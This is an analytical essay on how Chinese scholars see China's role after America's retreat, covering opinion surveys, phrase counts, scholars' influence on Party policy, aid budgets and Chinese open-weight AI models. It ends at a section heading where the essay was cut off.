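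The objection is correct that the denials prove little. Suppose a reader thinks China is equally likely to be a modest power or a patient rival, and expects such denials 95 percent of the time from a modest power and 90 percent from a rival. Hearing one should raise the reader's estimate that China is modest from 50 percent to just over 51. Because a modest power would also issue them, the denials are not evidence of a hidden plan either.

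Changes in official language are just as ambiguous, because a government that wanted calm and one that was biding its time would both soften their language. An analysis published by China Leadership Monitor found that Chinese newspapers' use of phrases about American decline had risen sharply over the past year. By late summer, according to Hass, official news outlets were using such phrases far less, perhaps because Beijing did not want to provoke Trump. The analyst Jia Min said in a May interview translated by Pekingnology (2026) that "the East is rising and the West is declining" had never been a permanent verdict. It no longer matched the official line, which was that China's rejuvenation and Trump's effort to make America great again could go forward together.

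There is less reason to suspect the scholars of coordinating what they say. They contradict one another in Chinese, for Chinese readers, and a campaign to hide China's ambitions would probably not have let Wu speculate about moving the UN to Shanghai. Da, however, argues against taking over America's role because China does not want it and is not strong enough, and the second reason will no longer hold if China keeps growing. He has himself pointed out that the United States became the largest economy in the late nineteenth century but took more than fifty years to assume global leadership, so an American professor in 1900 could have said sincerely that his country did not want Britain's role.

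Better evidence would be China accepting limits that would still bind it once it was stronger, such as a rule limiting its trade surplus or a court ruling on the reefs it has fortified. A patient rival that hoped to become a hegemon would lose much more from such limits than a modest power would. China's rejection of the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea counts against it, but large states commonly refuse such limits. The United States has never ratified the UN's law of the sea treaty, as The Asan Forum's *The Collapse of the US-led World Order* points out, and it still expects others to obey the treaty's rules.

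A rival preparing to lead the world would also commit resources to it, but the evidence suggests that China has mostly declined to do so. Some of its influence has required no such commitment. The Asan Forum argues that China found it easier to outvote Western democracies on the UN Human Rights Council once the United States had left. Hass finds that China has gained ground in Africa, Central Asia and South-East Asia and lost it in Latin America, while Europe, the Middle East and East Asia have not swung towards it. Gulf governments do not trust China to protect them.

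China has been much less reserved in its own region. In *Chinese Foreign Policy in 2026*, Eder (2026) suggested in January that signs of Beijing's willingness to exploit America's troubles could be found in its military and coast guard activity in the region and in economic measures against the United States. In a dispute with Japan this year, according to Hass, China combined military pressure with detentions of Japanese businesspeople and limits on rare earth exports. China is pushing its neighbours hard while leaving the burden of world order to others, so it seems more interested in getting its way in Asia than in preparing to take over America's global role.

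## How is opinion distributed, and how freely can it be published?

A few famous professors, such as Da Wei and Wu Xinbo, cannot show what the rest of their profession thinks. In *A Discipline Learning to React* (2026), a study of the programmes for 1,593 panels, the blogger yaqil found that more than four thousand named scholars took part in the annual conference of China's political scientists and international-relations specialists between 2010 and 2026. Researchers have tried to find out what scholars think by sorting opinion into schools, handing out questionnaires, collecting forecasts and counting phrases.

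### Shambaugh's seven schools

In *Coping with a Conflicted China* (2011), the American political scientist David Shambaugh placed Chinese opinion on a spectrum from isolation to full engagement with international institutions.

| School | What it wanted China to do |
|---|---|
| Nativism | Distrust the outside world and close the door to Western influence |
| Realism | Build a strong state and defend narrow national interests |
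| Major Powers | Put relations with the United States, Russia and perhaps the European Union first |
| Asia First | Keep its own neighbourhood stable |
| Global South | Side with developing countries and shift wealth and power towards them |
| Selective Multilateralism | Take on international tasks gradually, where its own security is involved |
| Globalism | Accept as much responsibility for global problems as its size implies |

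Shambaugh judged that the Realists dominated and that the Globalists had lost the argument since 2008. This is a well-informed impression based on his reading and conversations with Chinese specialists, but he gave no head count. He also warned that individuals mix ideas from several schools. For example, he classed Yan Xuetong as a Realist but also as an unlikely ally of the Globalists, because Yan wanted China to assert its power in international institutions.

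Most of the seven schools differ over which countries matter most to China, so a scholar's school is a weak guide to whether they think China should lead. Shambaugh put Wang Jisi, Jin Canrong and Wu Xinbo in the Major Powers school, but by 2026 Wang was stressing the limits on Chinese leadership, Jin was proposing security partnerships and Wu wanted China to be ready to host the UN.

Shambaugh's map of opinion is also dated. In 2011 he found near-agreement that "global governance" was a Western trap. One official told him that the Americans had tried to subvert China in the 1980s and contain it in the 1990s, and were now trying to overextend it. But in 2025 Xi Jinping used the term "global governance" to name one of his own initiatives. yaqil finds that global governance, the Global South and a distinctively Chinese body of knowledge now form the largest group of new topics at the scholars'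 conference, and attributes this more to a state campaign than to any crisis abroad.

### What scholars answered

In 2010 China's international-relations association met in Lanzhou and debated Deng Xiaoping's advice to keep a low profile. According to Shambaugh, the participants concluded that the advice was still sound. Within a few years, scholars surveyed at another conference gave a different answer.

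*How China Sees the World* (2019), by Feng, He and Li, draws on articles in five leading Chinese journals and on more than 1,200 questionnaires collected at the annual conference in Beijing from 2014 to 2017, about 300 a year. The scholars were confident that China was growing stronger, above all economically, but did not expect it to displace the United States in the foreseeable future. They saw China moving gradually towards the dominant position in Asia without challenging the existing world order. A majority wanted China to adjust its low-profile strategy. A majority also favoured military alliances, though opinion on that was more evenly divided.

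The support for alliances is surprising, because Yan had described himself in 2011 as part of a minority and the government still rejects alliances. In the journals, Feng and colleagues found more cautious arguments for revising the old principles without abandoning them. This may be because articles leave more room for qualifications than questionnaires do, but it could also be because answering a questionnaire is safer than signing an article. If safety explains much of the difference, the published debate understates how many scholars agree with Yan.

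The choice of conference may skew the sample the other way. Tsinghua, Yan's university, hosts it, and yaqil lists Yan as one of only four scholars who appear in all seventeen editions studied. Institutions in Beijing account for about half of all participation. Think tanks accounted for only 12 percent in the most recent period, so few of the people closest to officials take part. The questionnaire respondents came from the same conference, though they may not match the panelists exactly.

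Earlier surveys asked about the United States. In Beijing in the summer of 2012, Feng and He surveyed Chinese experts on the United States, and almost half expected it to remain the global hegemon for the next ten years. More than half saw Asian military issues, such as the South China Sea, as the hardest problem between the two countries. Most of the 2014–2017 respondents rated relations with Washington as neither good nor bad, and the rest more often forecast good relations than bad ones. The trade war began in 2018, and Feng and colleagues concluded that the scholars had been too optimistic.

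He and Feng discuss their 2013 survey in Griffith University's *How Chinese scholars think about Chinese foreign policy*. They do not claim that scholars' views represent or influence leaders' views. They quote the political scientist Daniel Lynch, who thinks scholars are worth studying precisely because they work within limits set by a very powerful Party-state.

*Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, 2025) reports a telephone poll that asked the general public more directly about leadership. Of the 1,002 adults interviewed in mainland China, 48 percent wanted China to share global leadership, 41 percent wanted it to take a dominant role, and 11 percent wanted it to have no leadership role. The margin of error is about four points on each figure, so the lead of shared leadership over dominance could be due to chance. The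 gap was much wider among people with a college degree, whose backgrounds are closer to the scholars', at 57 percent to 35.

Smeltz and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have censored themselves. This could have raised the figure for shared leadership, which resembles the official line. It does not explain well why 41 percent favored dominance, since officials say that China does not seek it, unless the question used a milder word in Chinese than the report does in English. The poll also does not show how many people would agree with Shi Yinhong, who could accept shared leadership and still think that China is doing too much.

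### How von Sydow filtered the forecasts

Von Sydow tried to separate what scholars believe from what they write to please the Party. The study's roughly 60 texts came from keyword searches of Chinese academic databases, and a few were scholarly pieces from the news media. Forecasts had to be explicit about whether something would happen or how likely it was. Von Sydow mostly left out conditional statements, and rejected texts that followed official statements too closely or seemed to have been written for a summit or state visit. Von Sydow paid extra attention to forecasts of outcomes the Party would dislike, because a scholar gains little favor with it by making them.

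Almost all the writers expected rivalry with the United States to continue, and Zheng Yongnian gave a preliminary estimate of 15 to 25 years. They thought war over Taiwan unlikely in the next few years. They often wrote of a multipolar world, but von Sydow noticed that they were so preoccupied with the United States that many seemed to have two poles in mind. None of the forecasts suggested that China aims to become a military power with global reach.

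Some of the unwelcome views found in the search were forecasts about Russia. Most writers expected China's partnership with Russia to last or grow closer, but Liu Fenghua wrote in 2024 that Russia's turn towards China would last only six to ten years, because Russia wants autonomy and would resume relations with the West if it could. Zhao Huasheng described a worst case in which China grows so much stronger than Russia that Moscow comes to see it as a threat.

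This method works well for finding the range of serious opinion, but it is a poor guide to how common each view is. Von Sydow discarded much of the writing on Russia as propaganda, so the remaining texts probably make scholars look more doubtful about Moscow than the full literature would. The method is also likely to exclude scholars who sincerely agree with the Party. Deciding what to exclude is a matter of judgement, and von Sydow kept a 2022 text in which Zhou Li, the retired Party diplomat, told readers they must "recognise and believe" that America could not stop China's rise.

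The scholars rarely mentioned demographic change. In one article, Wang Wen and Li Han counted it as a disadvantage for the West, but von Sydow found no mention that it is also working against China. Nobody forecast whether Taiwan would become part of China.

### Did talk of American decline rise or fall in 2026?

Counting phrases covers far more text and requires no guesses about sincerity, but it measures only wording. The clearest example is "great changes unseen in a century", which spread after officials adopted it. According to Leonard, Yuan Peng, later president of the think tank CICIR, used the phrase in essays after the global financial crisis, but very few articles contained it before 2017. The senior diplomat Yang Jiechi made it part of official doctrine that year, and Xi endorsed it in 2018. About 3,700 articles used it in 2018. By the end of 2022, a Chinese database held around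 40,000 articles containing it, which implies an average of about 9,000 a year after 2018. The increase followed Xi's speech too quickly for thousands of scholars to have reached the same view independently.

Two counts published in 2026 both used CNKI, a large database of Chinese journals and newspapers, but they measured different things, so their results seem to contradict each other. In February, Czin and Matthias's *Occidental Fall* reported a sharp rise in talk of Western decline. In August, Hass reported a steep fall.

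| Count | Phrase | Where | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czin and Matthias, February | A slogan about the East's rise and the West's decline, and another about "great changes unseen in a century" | Academic journals | Well down since 2021 |
| Czin and Matthias, February | The same two slogans | Newspapers | Sharply up over the past year |
| Hass, August | "American decline" | Newspapers and journals together | Steeply down |

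Hass describes the fall as one in official news outlets, but his chart is labelled as covering all sources, so a drop in academic articles could account for part of it. The choice of phrase also matters, because an editor who wants to avoid annoying Donald Trump can cut "American decline" and keep "great changes unseen in a century", which does not name the United States.

The timing of the counts may explain some of the remaining difference. Czin and Matthias also searched for "American decline" in all sources, and they drew conclusions about the whole of 2026 from that chart and one other. In February, the charts could have included only two months of data for 2026, or a projection. If they used a projection, part of the later "fall" may only mean that it was too high. August's count was also made before the year ended. Newspapers may well have become quieter, as Hass believes, but repeating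 February's newspaper search for the same two slogans would test this better.

Neither count shows how many people believe that America is declining, because a search for the phrase also finds articles in which scholars such as Zheng Yongnian warn readers not to rely on it. The journals' use of the slogans also doesn't track Xi's opinion. It was falling in 2023, when Xi told new members of the Party's Central Committee about "the rise of the East and decline of the West" in a speech that the Party did not publish until January 2025.

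### Rewards for following the slogans

Scholars have practical reasons to adopt official phrases. Stevens explains in *Chinese Scholarly Perspectives on the US-Promoted Indo-Pacific Concept and Strategy* that they can learn from a new slogan which ideas officials want developed. The state also decides which subjects get resources. According to yaqil, the education ministry in 2022 raised national-security studies and area studies to the administrative tier that controls funding and degrees, and left international relations one level below. A young lecturer who needs a grant has good reason to present a paper on fishing disputes as a paper on national security.

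But scholars were already moving in that direction. At the conference, panels on security first outnumbered panels on theory in 2014–2016, years before the ministry acted. The same wars and sanctions worried both the government and scholars, so a topic's popularity doesn't prove that scholars were obeying the government.

In a 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs Review, a journal published under the foreign ministry's supervision, Yan Xuetong complained about the effect of slogans. Xi has called on social scientists to build an "independent knowledge system" for China. In the essay, translated as *Yan Xuetong* (2026), Yan wrote that conferences and articles on this project explained at length why it was necessary and politically important, but produced very little scholarship. He argued that scholars need both the ability to do original research and the right to choose their own aims, questions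 and methods. In his view, a body of knowledge forms as researchers criticise one another's work, without anyone needing to design it from above.

Yan accepts Xi's goal and presents freedom as the way to reach it, much as he defends criticism of rulers as a way to improve their decisions. He does not ask for researchers to have a right to publish any conclusion they reach, and he says that in most cases they can already choose their methods. A ministry's journal printed his request for more freedom in this form from a scholar of his standing, but its editor might have rejected the same request from a junior lecturer.

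Yan also observed that Chinese scholars cite and criticise each other less than American scholars do. This makes opinion harder to measure, because scholars who disagree may publish separate articles without mentioning the disagreement.

### What can hardly be printed

A scholar can call Belt and Road projects wasteful, as Shi Yinhong does, as long as he does not blame Xi. Xu Zhangrun, a law professor at Tsinghua, complained in 2018 about foreign aid and extravagant conferences, but he also attacked Xi's rule more broadly. Tsinghua suspended him in 2019. In July 2020 the police detained him for several days, and the university dismissed him.

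Taiwan is the most important gap in the published debate for anyone trying to judge China's intentions. Scholars can say war is unlikely, and Zhang Weiwei was able to suggest acting decisively if the moment came, but nobody could safely argue in a Chinese journal that China should accept Taiwan's permanent separation. Leonard adds that China's military preparations for Taiwan are too sensitive to feature much in academic debate. Published articles are therefore a poor guide to how willing China is to use force there.

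The limits on what scholars can publish about Russia are harder to predict. In March 2022 Hu Wei, a scholar at a body linked to the State Council, urged China to break with Vladimir Putin over the invasion of Ukraine, and censors blocked the website that had published his essay. But Feng Yujun has continued to question the partnership with Moscow in public.

Expressing pessimism about the economy can also be risky. In December 2024 the economist Gao Shanwen told an audience in Washington that China's true growth rate had probably averaged about 2 percent in recent years, compared with an official figure of nearly 5 percent. The authorities reportedly barred him from speaking in public afterwards. If scholars avoid publishing low growth estimates, published forecasts of China's power will be too high on average, including those that advocates of leadership rely on.

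### Why one dissent can outweigh many agreements

These pressures can make opposition look rarer than it is. Suppose that 60 out of 100 scholars support a policy and 40 oppose it. Each supporter publishes one article in its favour. Of the opponents, 20 also write one in favour because it helps their careers, 15 write about something else, and 5 publish one article each stating their objections. A reader would find 80 articles for the policy and 5 against, and might conclude that about 6 percent of scholars oppose it, when the true figure is 40 percent.

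In this example, every objection is sincere, but a quarter of the favourable articles are not. A published dissent is therefore better evidence of its author's views than a favourable article is, and it suggests that others agree but keep quiet. Published dissents can't show how many others there are, since the same 5 objections could appear if only those 5 scholars were opposed. The questionnaires are therefore valuable despite their skewed sample.

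Some dissent is less independent than it looks. An official may want a professor to test reactions to a policy change before the government commits to it. Criticizing the government as too soft on foreigners is also usually safer than criticizing it as too aggressive. Shambaugh noted that foreign ministry officials constantly had to reckon with online nationalists who called them weak. Shi's warnings about overreach therefore deserve more weight as evidence than a popular commentator's call for firmness.

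Selective translation further distorts the picture for readers who depend on English. Translators have limited time, and a bold article attracts more interest than another restatement of the official position. Pekingnology, for example, introduced Yan's essay by saying that it "reads rather differently from the others" in the same symposium. Such choices bring out informative dissents, but they probably also make Chinese scholars as a group seem more outspoken, in both hawkish and liberal directions, than they are in Chinese.

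## How far do scholars' arguments shape Party policy?

Even an opinion that most scholars sincerely hold is a poor guide to China's behaviour if officials ignore it. Officials seldom say whose advice they took, so researchers have to infer it from which scholars have access to the leaders and whether an idea appeared in academic writing before it appeared in policy.

### How advice reaches the leaders

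The Politburo Standing Committee, a group of seven leaders headed by Xi Jinping, decides the direction of foreign policy. The Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi also chairs, brings together proposals from the foreign ministry, the armed forces and the State Council. Scholars work outside this circle. Mokry (2025), in *Do China’s Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, counts 25 Chinese think tanks that deal with international affairs. Their analysts and university scholars can reach officials in several ways:

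- They write internal reports for ministries and Party offices, which do not publish them.
- Ministries commission studies from them on questions that officials have chosen.
- A few brief the Politburo, which since 2002 has held regular study sessions, often with a lecture by an outside expert. Qin Yaqing, who disagreed with Yan Xuetong about alliances, lectured on the world situation in 2004 and on global governance in 2015.
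- Some sit on advisory bodies, as Shi Yinhong did at the State Council, or work for a time in Chinese embassies.
- They meet foreigners at unofficial dialogues, which officials may attend in a private capacity. A scholar can then tell a ministry how Americans reacted to an idea before the government has committed itself to it.

Scholars with access to Party leaders do not necessarily influence policy. Someone close to the leaders chooses the topic and lecturer for a study session, so an invitation may only mean that the lecturer already agrees with the leaders. *Chinese Scholars and Foreign Policy* (Feng and He, 2019) mentions a critic who called advising the leaders a "futile effort" because layers of bureaucracy filter out most reports. Outsiders also cannot read the internal reports, and a scholar who criticizes a policy bluntly in private may publish only a mild article about it or nothing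 at all.

### Influence, testing or justification?

Feng and He propose four models of how scholars relate to policy, and leave open which is right. Each would leave different evidence behind.

| Model | What happens | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Experts who share specialist knowledge persuade officials | Officials change course and adopt the experts' distinctive ideas |
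| Free market of ideas | Scholars offer competing ideas and officials pick the ones they find useful | Several proposals circulate before a decision, and officials choose one on its merits |
| Policy signalling | Scholars air a controversial idea so that the government can test reactions | The author is close to officials, who wait for the response before committing themselves |
| Mirroring policy | Scholarly debate reflects changes in policy and domestic politics | Articles on a subject multiply after the leaders take it up |

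An article that appears after a decision cannot have caused it, and even when the article came first, the scholar and the officials may have reached the same conclusion separately. Distinctive details are better evidence of influence than timing, because two people are less likely to come up with them separately. If a policy reproduces an unusual feature of one scholar's proposal, it probably owes something to that scholar.

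Some researchers think Chinese scholars mostly justify what the government has already decided. Feng and He accept that this describes much Chinese scholarship, but answer that when scholars disagree, the two sides cannot both be speaking for the government. Such disagreement is a good reason to believe the scholars are thinking for themselves, but the leaders could still ignore both sides.

Mokry argues that influence depends on how close experts are to the state and how strongly the state signals that it wants advice. From 2015 the Party told its agencies to share their needs with think tanks and consult them more. In the following years, analysts at institutes in Shanghai and Guangdong, with few direct ties to the central government, helped shape official language on reforming global economic governance. Their reports explained what was wrong with the existing system and how China might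 change it. But the government may have already decided to pursue reform before it asked for reasons to do so.

Scholars with closer ties to the state could influence policy even when it wanted less advice. In 2016 Wang Yiwei argued that China should learn from America's practice of offering solutions that many countries could use. Mokry links such arguments to the global initiatives that Xi launched from 2021. The evidence for this link is weaker, because the initiatives began five years after Wang made his argument, and Xi had launched the Belt and Road before Wang made it.

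### The short life of "peaceful rise"

The best-documented case of a scholar's idea reaching China's leaders is Zheng Bijian's "peaceful rise". Zheng had been executive vice-president of the Central Party School under Hu Jintao, before Hu became China's leader. After visiting the United States in late 2002, Zheng worried that Americans saw China as a threat, and he proposed research on how China could rise without war. He presented the phrase at an international forum in November 2003. Premier Wen Jiabao used it at Harvard in December, and Hu used it later that month and again at the February 2004 Politburo study session where Qin lectured.

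Critics inside China argued that "rise" could alarm neighbouring countries and that "peaceful" could persuade Taiwan that Beijing would never use force. By April Hu was speaking of "peaceful development" instead of "peaceful rise". Feng and He cite research by Bonnie Glaser and Evan Medeiros, who found that think-tank analysts and university scholars had influenced this change.

Zheng's phrase was distinctive and the leaders repeated it within weeks, which is strong evidence of influence. It also fits the signalling model, because the leaders let Zheng try the phrase in public before using it themselves. But the dispute was over wording. Whichever phrase its leaders used, China kept building up its forces and threatening to use them if Taiwan declared independence.

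### March West and the Belt and Road

Wang Jisi published his proposal that China turn west in October 2012, and Xi announced the Silk Road Economic Belt eleven months later. Lo thinks Wang formulated the economic and strategic rationale for the Belt and Road, and describes him as one of the most influential advisers to the foreign-policy establishment. Wang was certainly prominent enough for policymakers to listen to him.

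But the government was already under pressure to look west. It had plans for the western provinces and had been buying gas from Turkmenistan since 2009, and steel and cement makers needed new customers. Zhou Yongkang visited Kabul a month before Wang's article appeared, and Liu Yazhou and Gao Bai had already proposed turning west.

The details of the Belt and Road do not clearly show Wang's influence either. His most unusual suggestion was that China should help the United States in Afghanistan and Pakistan. China's State Council Information Office still describes the Belt and Road under five headings (policy, infrastructure, trade, finance and contacts between peoples), none of which is cooperation with Washington. Xi also added a sea route in October 2013, so scholars who had told China to turn to the sea could claim some credit too.

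Wang and the government were therefore probably responding to the same pressures. His article may have given officials a clearer argument for a plan they were already forming, but only internal documents could confirm this.

### The alliances China has not formed

The government has not adopted Yan Xuetong's call for military alliances, despite its unusual advantages. Yan was famous and repeated the call for years, and most of the scholars Feng and colleagues surveyed between 2014 and 2017 favoured alliances. According to Yang, Da Wei said in June 2026 that China's growing influence rested on a network of partnerships rather than alliances.

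Following Yan's advice to form alliances would be risky, and it would also undercut Beijing's own campaign against them. Beijing has spent years telling other governments that American alliances are relics of the Cold War, and according to Hass it wants security blocs abolished. Officials may also share Qin's doubt that any major power would accept an alliance with China.

The government did become more assertive, as Yan had wanted, but he deserves little credit if Xi already preferred such a policy. His experience suggests that a majority of scholars cannot move the leaders towards a policy those leaders dislike.

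### What China spent after USAID closed

China's conduct since 2025 offers a different test of the scholars' influence, because Washington's retreat has made many of their proposals practical. China had already set its 2025 budget when the United States closed its aid agency, so 2026 was the first year it could budget for a response. Yun Sun, the Stimson Center analyst who had explained March West to American readers, compared China's 2025 and 2026 budgets in *Trump 2.0*.

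| Budget line | 2025 (yuan) | 2026 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce ministry, foreign aid | 22.4 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Finance ministry, donations to international organisations | 4.46 billion | 4.44 billion |
| Finance ministry, international cooperation | 45 million | 37.5 million |

The commerce ministry manages most of China's bilateral aid. Its extra billion yuan is worth about $145 million, which would replace roughly a third of one percent of USAID's budget of about $42 billion in the 2023 financial year. China has not published complete aid figures since 2018, and these budgets leave out most of its lending abroad, though this lending has shrunk too.

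China's share of the regular UN budget rose from less than 1 percent in 2000 to over 20 percent in 2025, and it has paid in full, according to the government's June 2026 white paper. Most of the rise reflects China's economic growth, because the UN calculates these shares mainly from national income. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Words Without Money* (2026) describes China as uneasy with the language of global leadership but increasingly willing to carry the financial burden. Voluntary donations are a better measure of willingness, and they fell slightly in Sun's figures.

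Beijing also held back during the war with Iran. It relied on its oil reserves, varied suppliers and renewable energy to get through the shortage, and Hass finds no major change of policy in the short term. Sun writes that Beijing continued to give Iran political and military assistance but stayed fairly detached. Chinese commentators told Gulf governments that American bases had made them targets. When Xi spoke to the Saudi and Emirati crown princes, he did not criticise the United States and presented China as a supporter of peace. Sun finds no clear evidence that Saudi Arabia or the UAE reduced its security cooperation with Washington as a result.

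### A design for world order

The government has continued to promote its own design for world order while spending little more. In the white paper, it proposes five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, putting people at the centre, and taking real action. It says the existing system needs reform but should not be "dismantled and rebuilt in full". It blames "a certain major power" for leaving international bodies and withholding money from them.

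China has put diplomatic effort into this design. It started the International Organization for Mediation, a body for settling disputes between states, which opened in Hong Kong in October 2025 with 33 founding members. In May 2026, when China chaired the UN Security Council, foreign minister Wang Yi led a debate in New York on the UN Charter. Two days later he convened the countries that support Xi's governance initiative (Hao Wu, *Why China Insists on the “Existing International Order”*, 2026).

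Hope (2026) argues in *White Paper Promotes New World Order* that the government's denials are a distraction and that Beijing is gradually building a new order through existing institutions. He points out that the Chinese text calls reform "an historical process", which the translators softened to a "gradual historical process". He treats the reassuring passages as persuasion but the ambitious ones as evidence. This is partly fair, because a government is more credible when it admits something that weakens its case. But boasts about leading the Global South are also persuasion, aimed at both Chinese and foreign readers.

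Hope also shows scholars following the official line. Two Fudan academics wrote that the initiative was not intended to "subvert or replace" the existing order, and Wu Zhicheng of the Central Party School told state television much the same. They were explaining an initiative Xi had already launched, so their agreement is not evidence that scholars shaped it.

In Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), Yu Jie suggests that China might promote such a design without devoting many resources to it, because Beijing wants to change the principles by which countries share public goods and does not necessarily want to become their main supplier. American Security Project's *China's Leadership Ambitions Depend on America's Retreat* goes further, describing China as "readily stepping up to claim" the vacuum. It cites the more than 60 countries that have joined the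 governance initiative's group of friends, but joining requires very little of a government.

China's own behaviour makes it harder to win followers. In the white paper, the government condemns unilateral sanctions and the use of one country's laws to control business elsewhere. But Hass describes a growing set of Chinese legal and economic tools for punishing states that defy China, some of which also reach beyond China's borders. When China used such pressure on Japan, Japan moved closer to the United States and increased its defence spending.

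China's conduct does not fully match any scholar's advice. The flat aid budget is consistent with what Shi Yinhong advised before the government set it, but the quarrel with Japan is the kind of new front he wanted China to avoid. Da Wei did not want China to fill the vacuum, but he also thought it could not keep running such a large trade surplus. Sun reports that the surplus with the European Union alone reached $392 billion in 2025, more than the surplus with the United States. The government has mostly done what required little sacrifice, which suggests that budgets and its own preferences explain more than the scholars' arguments do.

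Wu Xinbo appealed for "real money" in July 2026, several months after the government had set that year's budget, so the 2027 budget will be a fairer test of whether the appeal had any influence.

### Patience, bargaining or lack of will?

Hass, Sun and Viola Rothschild agree that China has not taken on the burdens America used to carry, but they explain this differently. Hass thinks Beijing is waiting patiently for other countries to recognise it as a leader. He thinks the plan may fail, because China wants the influence without the burdens and its exports are destroying jobs in countries whose support it needs.

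Sun puts more weight on bargaining. She argues that America's retreat has made China less willing to accommodate American allies, because Beijing thinks they now have fewer alternatives. The leaders of France, Britain, Germany and Spain all visited Beijing between December 2025 and April 2026, but China shifted little on trade or Ukraine. Wang Yi had already told the EU's foreign-policy chief that China could not accept a Russian defeat.

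Rothschild (2026) concludes in *China Views U.S. Foreign Aid Retrenchment as a ‘Historic Opportunity’* that Beijing appears to have neither the capacity nor the will to replace America as the leading aid donor. Beijing funded a few well-publicised projects that the Americans had abandoned, but its aid budgets levelled off. Chinese experts saw a historic opportunity but still recommended caution and continuity.

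Lack of money is probably a smaller obstacle than lack of will. China's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year, so matching USAID's $42 billion would take about 0.2 percent of its output. China would also need trained staff and organisations able to run clinics or deliver food in dozens of countries, which would take years to build up.

The three accounts are not fully independent. Hass cites Sun on aid and Yu on the tension between ambition and restraint, while Sun and Rothschild both use the budgets of the same Chinese ministries. Their agreement about spending therefore rests largely on one set of figures. Their explanations differ, however. If Washington began courting Europe again, Beijing would offer Europeans better terms by Sun's reasoning, but it would have less reason to change course if Hass is right about patience.

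### Fewer ways in under Xi

When several leaders and ministries had real influence over policy, a scholar whose idea one office rejected could try another. Critics of "peaceful rise" had enough access to help get the phrase dropped, even though Hu himself had used it. Xi now chairs several of the Party's central commissions, and Mokry writes that this has reduced fragmentation among the agencies and concentrated authority at the top. This probably helps the government act consistently, but it also leaves scholars with unwelcome arguments fewer offices to approach.

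Mokry finds that the state was fairly open to university scholars' ideas from 2013 to 2016, when the national social science fund was expanding its list of topics in international relations. After Xi called for tighter political control of universities in a 2016 speech, the share of these topics fell, and scholars who wanted the largest grants increasingly had to use Party concepts. Universities also restricted travel and meetings with foreigners. This weakens the unofficial dialogues in particular, because scholars who meet fewer foreigners have less to tell ministries.

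Think tanks gained money and status in the same years, so the Party still wanted some kinds of advice. Stevens, summarising Feng and He, writes that think-tank staff usually produce short-term analyses that justify existing policy, while university scholars have more time to work out where the country should go. If that is right, Xi is getting more help carrying out his policies and less advice that questions them.

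Because power is concentrated in Xi's hands, an adviser he trusts could have more influence. Wang Huning, a former politics professor at Fudan, joined the Party's central research office in 1995, worked for three successive leaders and now sits on the Standing Committee. He gained that influence by leaving academic life, so his career gives professors who publish their disagreements little reason to expect similar influence.

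Personal rule also makes bad advice more embarrassing. On 31 October 2025 Xi met Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, known for her hard line on China. Days later she angered Beijing with remarks about a possible conflict over Taiwan. According to Sun, critics blamed China's policy officials for not foreseeing this and for letting Xi hold the meeting, and the grievance contributed to China's harsh treatment of Japan afterward. After such an episode, advisers have good reason not to recommend conciliatory gestures that might embarrass Xi.

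## How do Chinese scholars think AI will change world power?

The Chinese government has been reluctant to pay for the aid and security that the United States used to supply. AI could bring it influence more cheaply, because once a company has trained a model, it can let foreigners use it at little extra cost. Some Chinese scholars see an opportunity in this, while others think AI is making the United States stronger.

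### Where China stands

At the end of 2026 the strongest public models are American. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) partly credits Washington's export controls, which keep the best American chips out of China, though Chinese companies are finding ways to narrow the gap. In July the Chinese company Moonshot alarmed American policymakers with Kimi K3, a cheap model that handled complex tasks well. But Moonshot admitted in its technical report that Kimi K3 was behind the strongest American models overall, as Cai Cuihong of Fudan University noted in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026).

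China leads in open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and adapt it. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret and sell access. American models' share of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, fell from 60 percent in 2022 to 16 percent by November 2025, according to *Surrounding American AI from the South* (Colville 2026). Alibaba's Qwen models had more than half of the world's open-model downloads by March 2026, according to a Foreign Policy article summarised by the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Singapore's government had already chosen Qwen as the basis for its national model.

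Price explains much of this. The same article reports that an earlier Kimi model cost about $4 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) it produced. Two leading American models of the time scored similarly on tests but cost six to eight times as much. An Indonesian researcher told Colville that developers in Indonesia considered Anthropic's Claude better but always chose the cheaper model.

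Download counts make China look stronger than it is, because closed models can't be downloaded, so using ChatGPT adds nothing to the American share. Cai also cites a Stanford estimate that private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times higher in the United States than in China, though she notes that the estimate excludes Chinese state funds.

### Di Dongsheng's "countryside"

Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University, thinks China can compete in AI in a way similar to how Mao Zedong's forces fought the Chinese civil war, building up strength in rural areas before taking the cities. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares the developing world and the many programmers who want free models to the countryside.

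Di compares American AI companies to Daoists seeking immortality, because they hope that one general model will suddenly surpass human experts in every field. He compares Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman. He says Chinese companies improve particular tasks in mines, ports, workshops and hospitals, and earn money from customers early. He also says China's open models stop American companies from gaining a monopoly and win over foreign developers.

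He expects data and cash flow to decide the contest. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and he thinks whichever country's AI draws on their data and earns money from them will improve faster. He therefore wants the state to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, "even at a loss if necessary". The products he lists include self-driving cars, teaching aids and military systems.

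The weakness of this plan is that open models bring in little data or money. A hospital in Jakarta that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't have to send Alibaba patient records or pay it. If the hospital uses Alibaba's online service instead, Alibaba may get both, but the hospital depends on a foreign company that can cut it off. Di wants both the popularity that comes from letting users run models themselves and the income that comes from an online service.

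Liu Shaoshan, who works on AI for robots, suggests a source of influence that depends less on data. In *China's AI Gambit*, he recalls how the United States spread TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet, and argues that the standards exported with AI systems will matter for power in this century. Companies that build their software around a Chinese model will find it costly to switch, even if the model was free. But the internet also shows the limits of this influence, because China used the same open rules to build a censored network and technology companies that compete with America's.

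Di's talk of "land-grabbing" and diplomatic pressure could also put governments off. Cai recommends almost the opposite for middle powers such as France and Japan. She wants China to give them another supplier and more bargaining power, without replacing their dependence on the United States with dependence on China. This would give China less control, but the offer would be easier for them to accept.

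### Is American power in AI growing?

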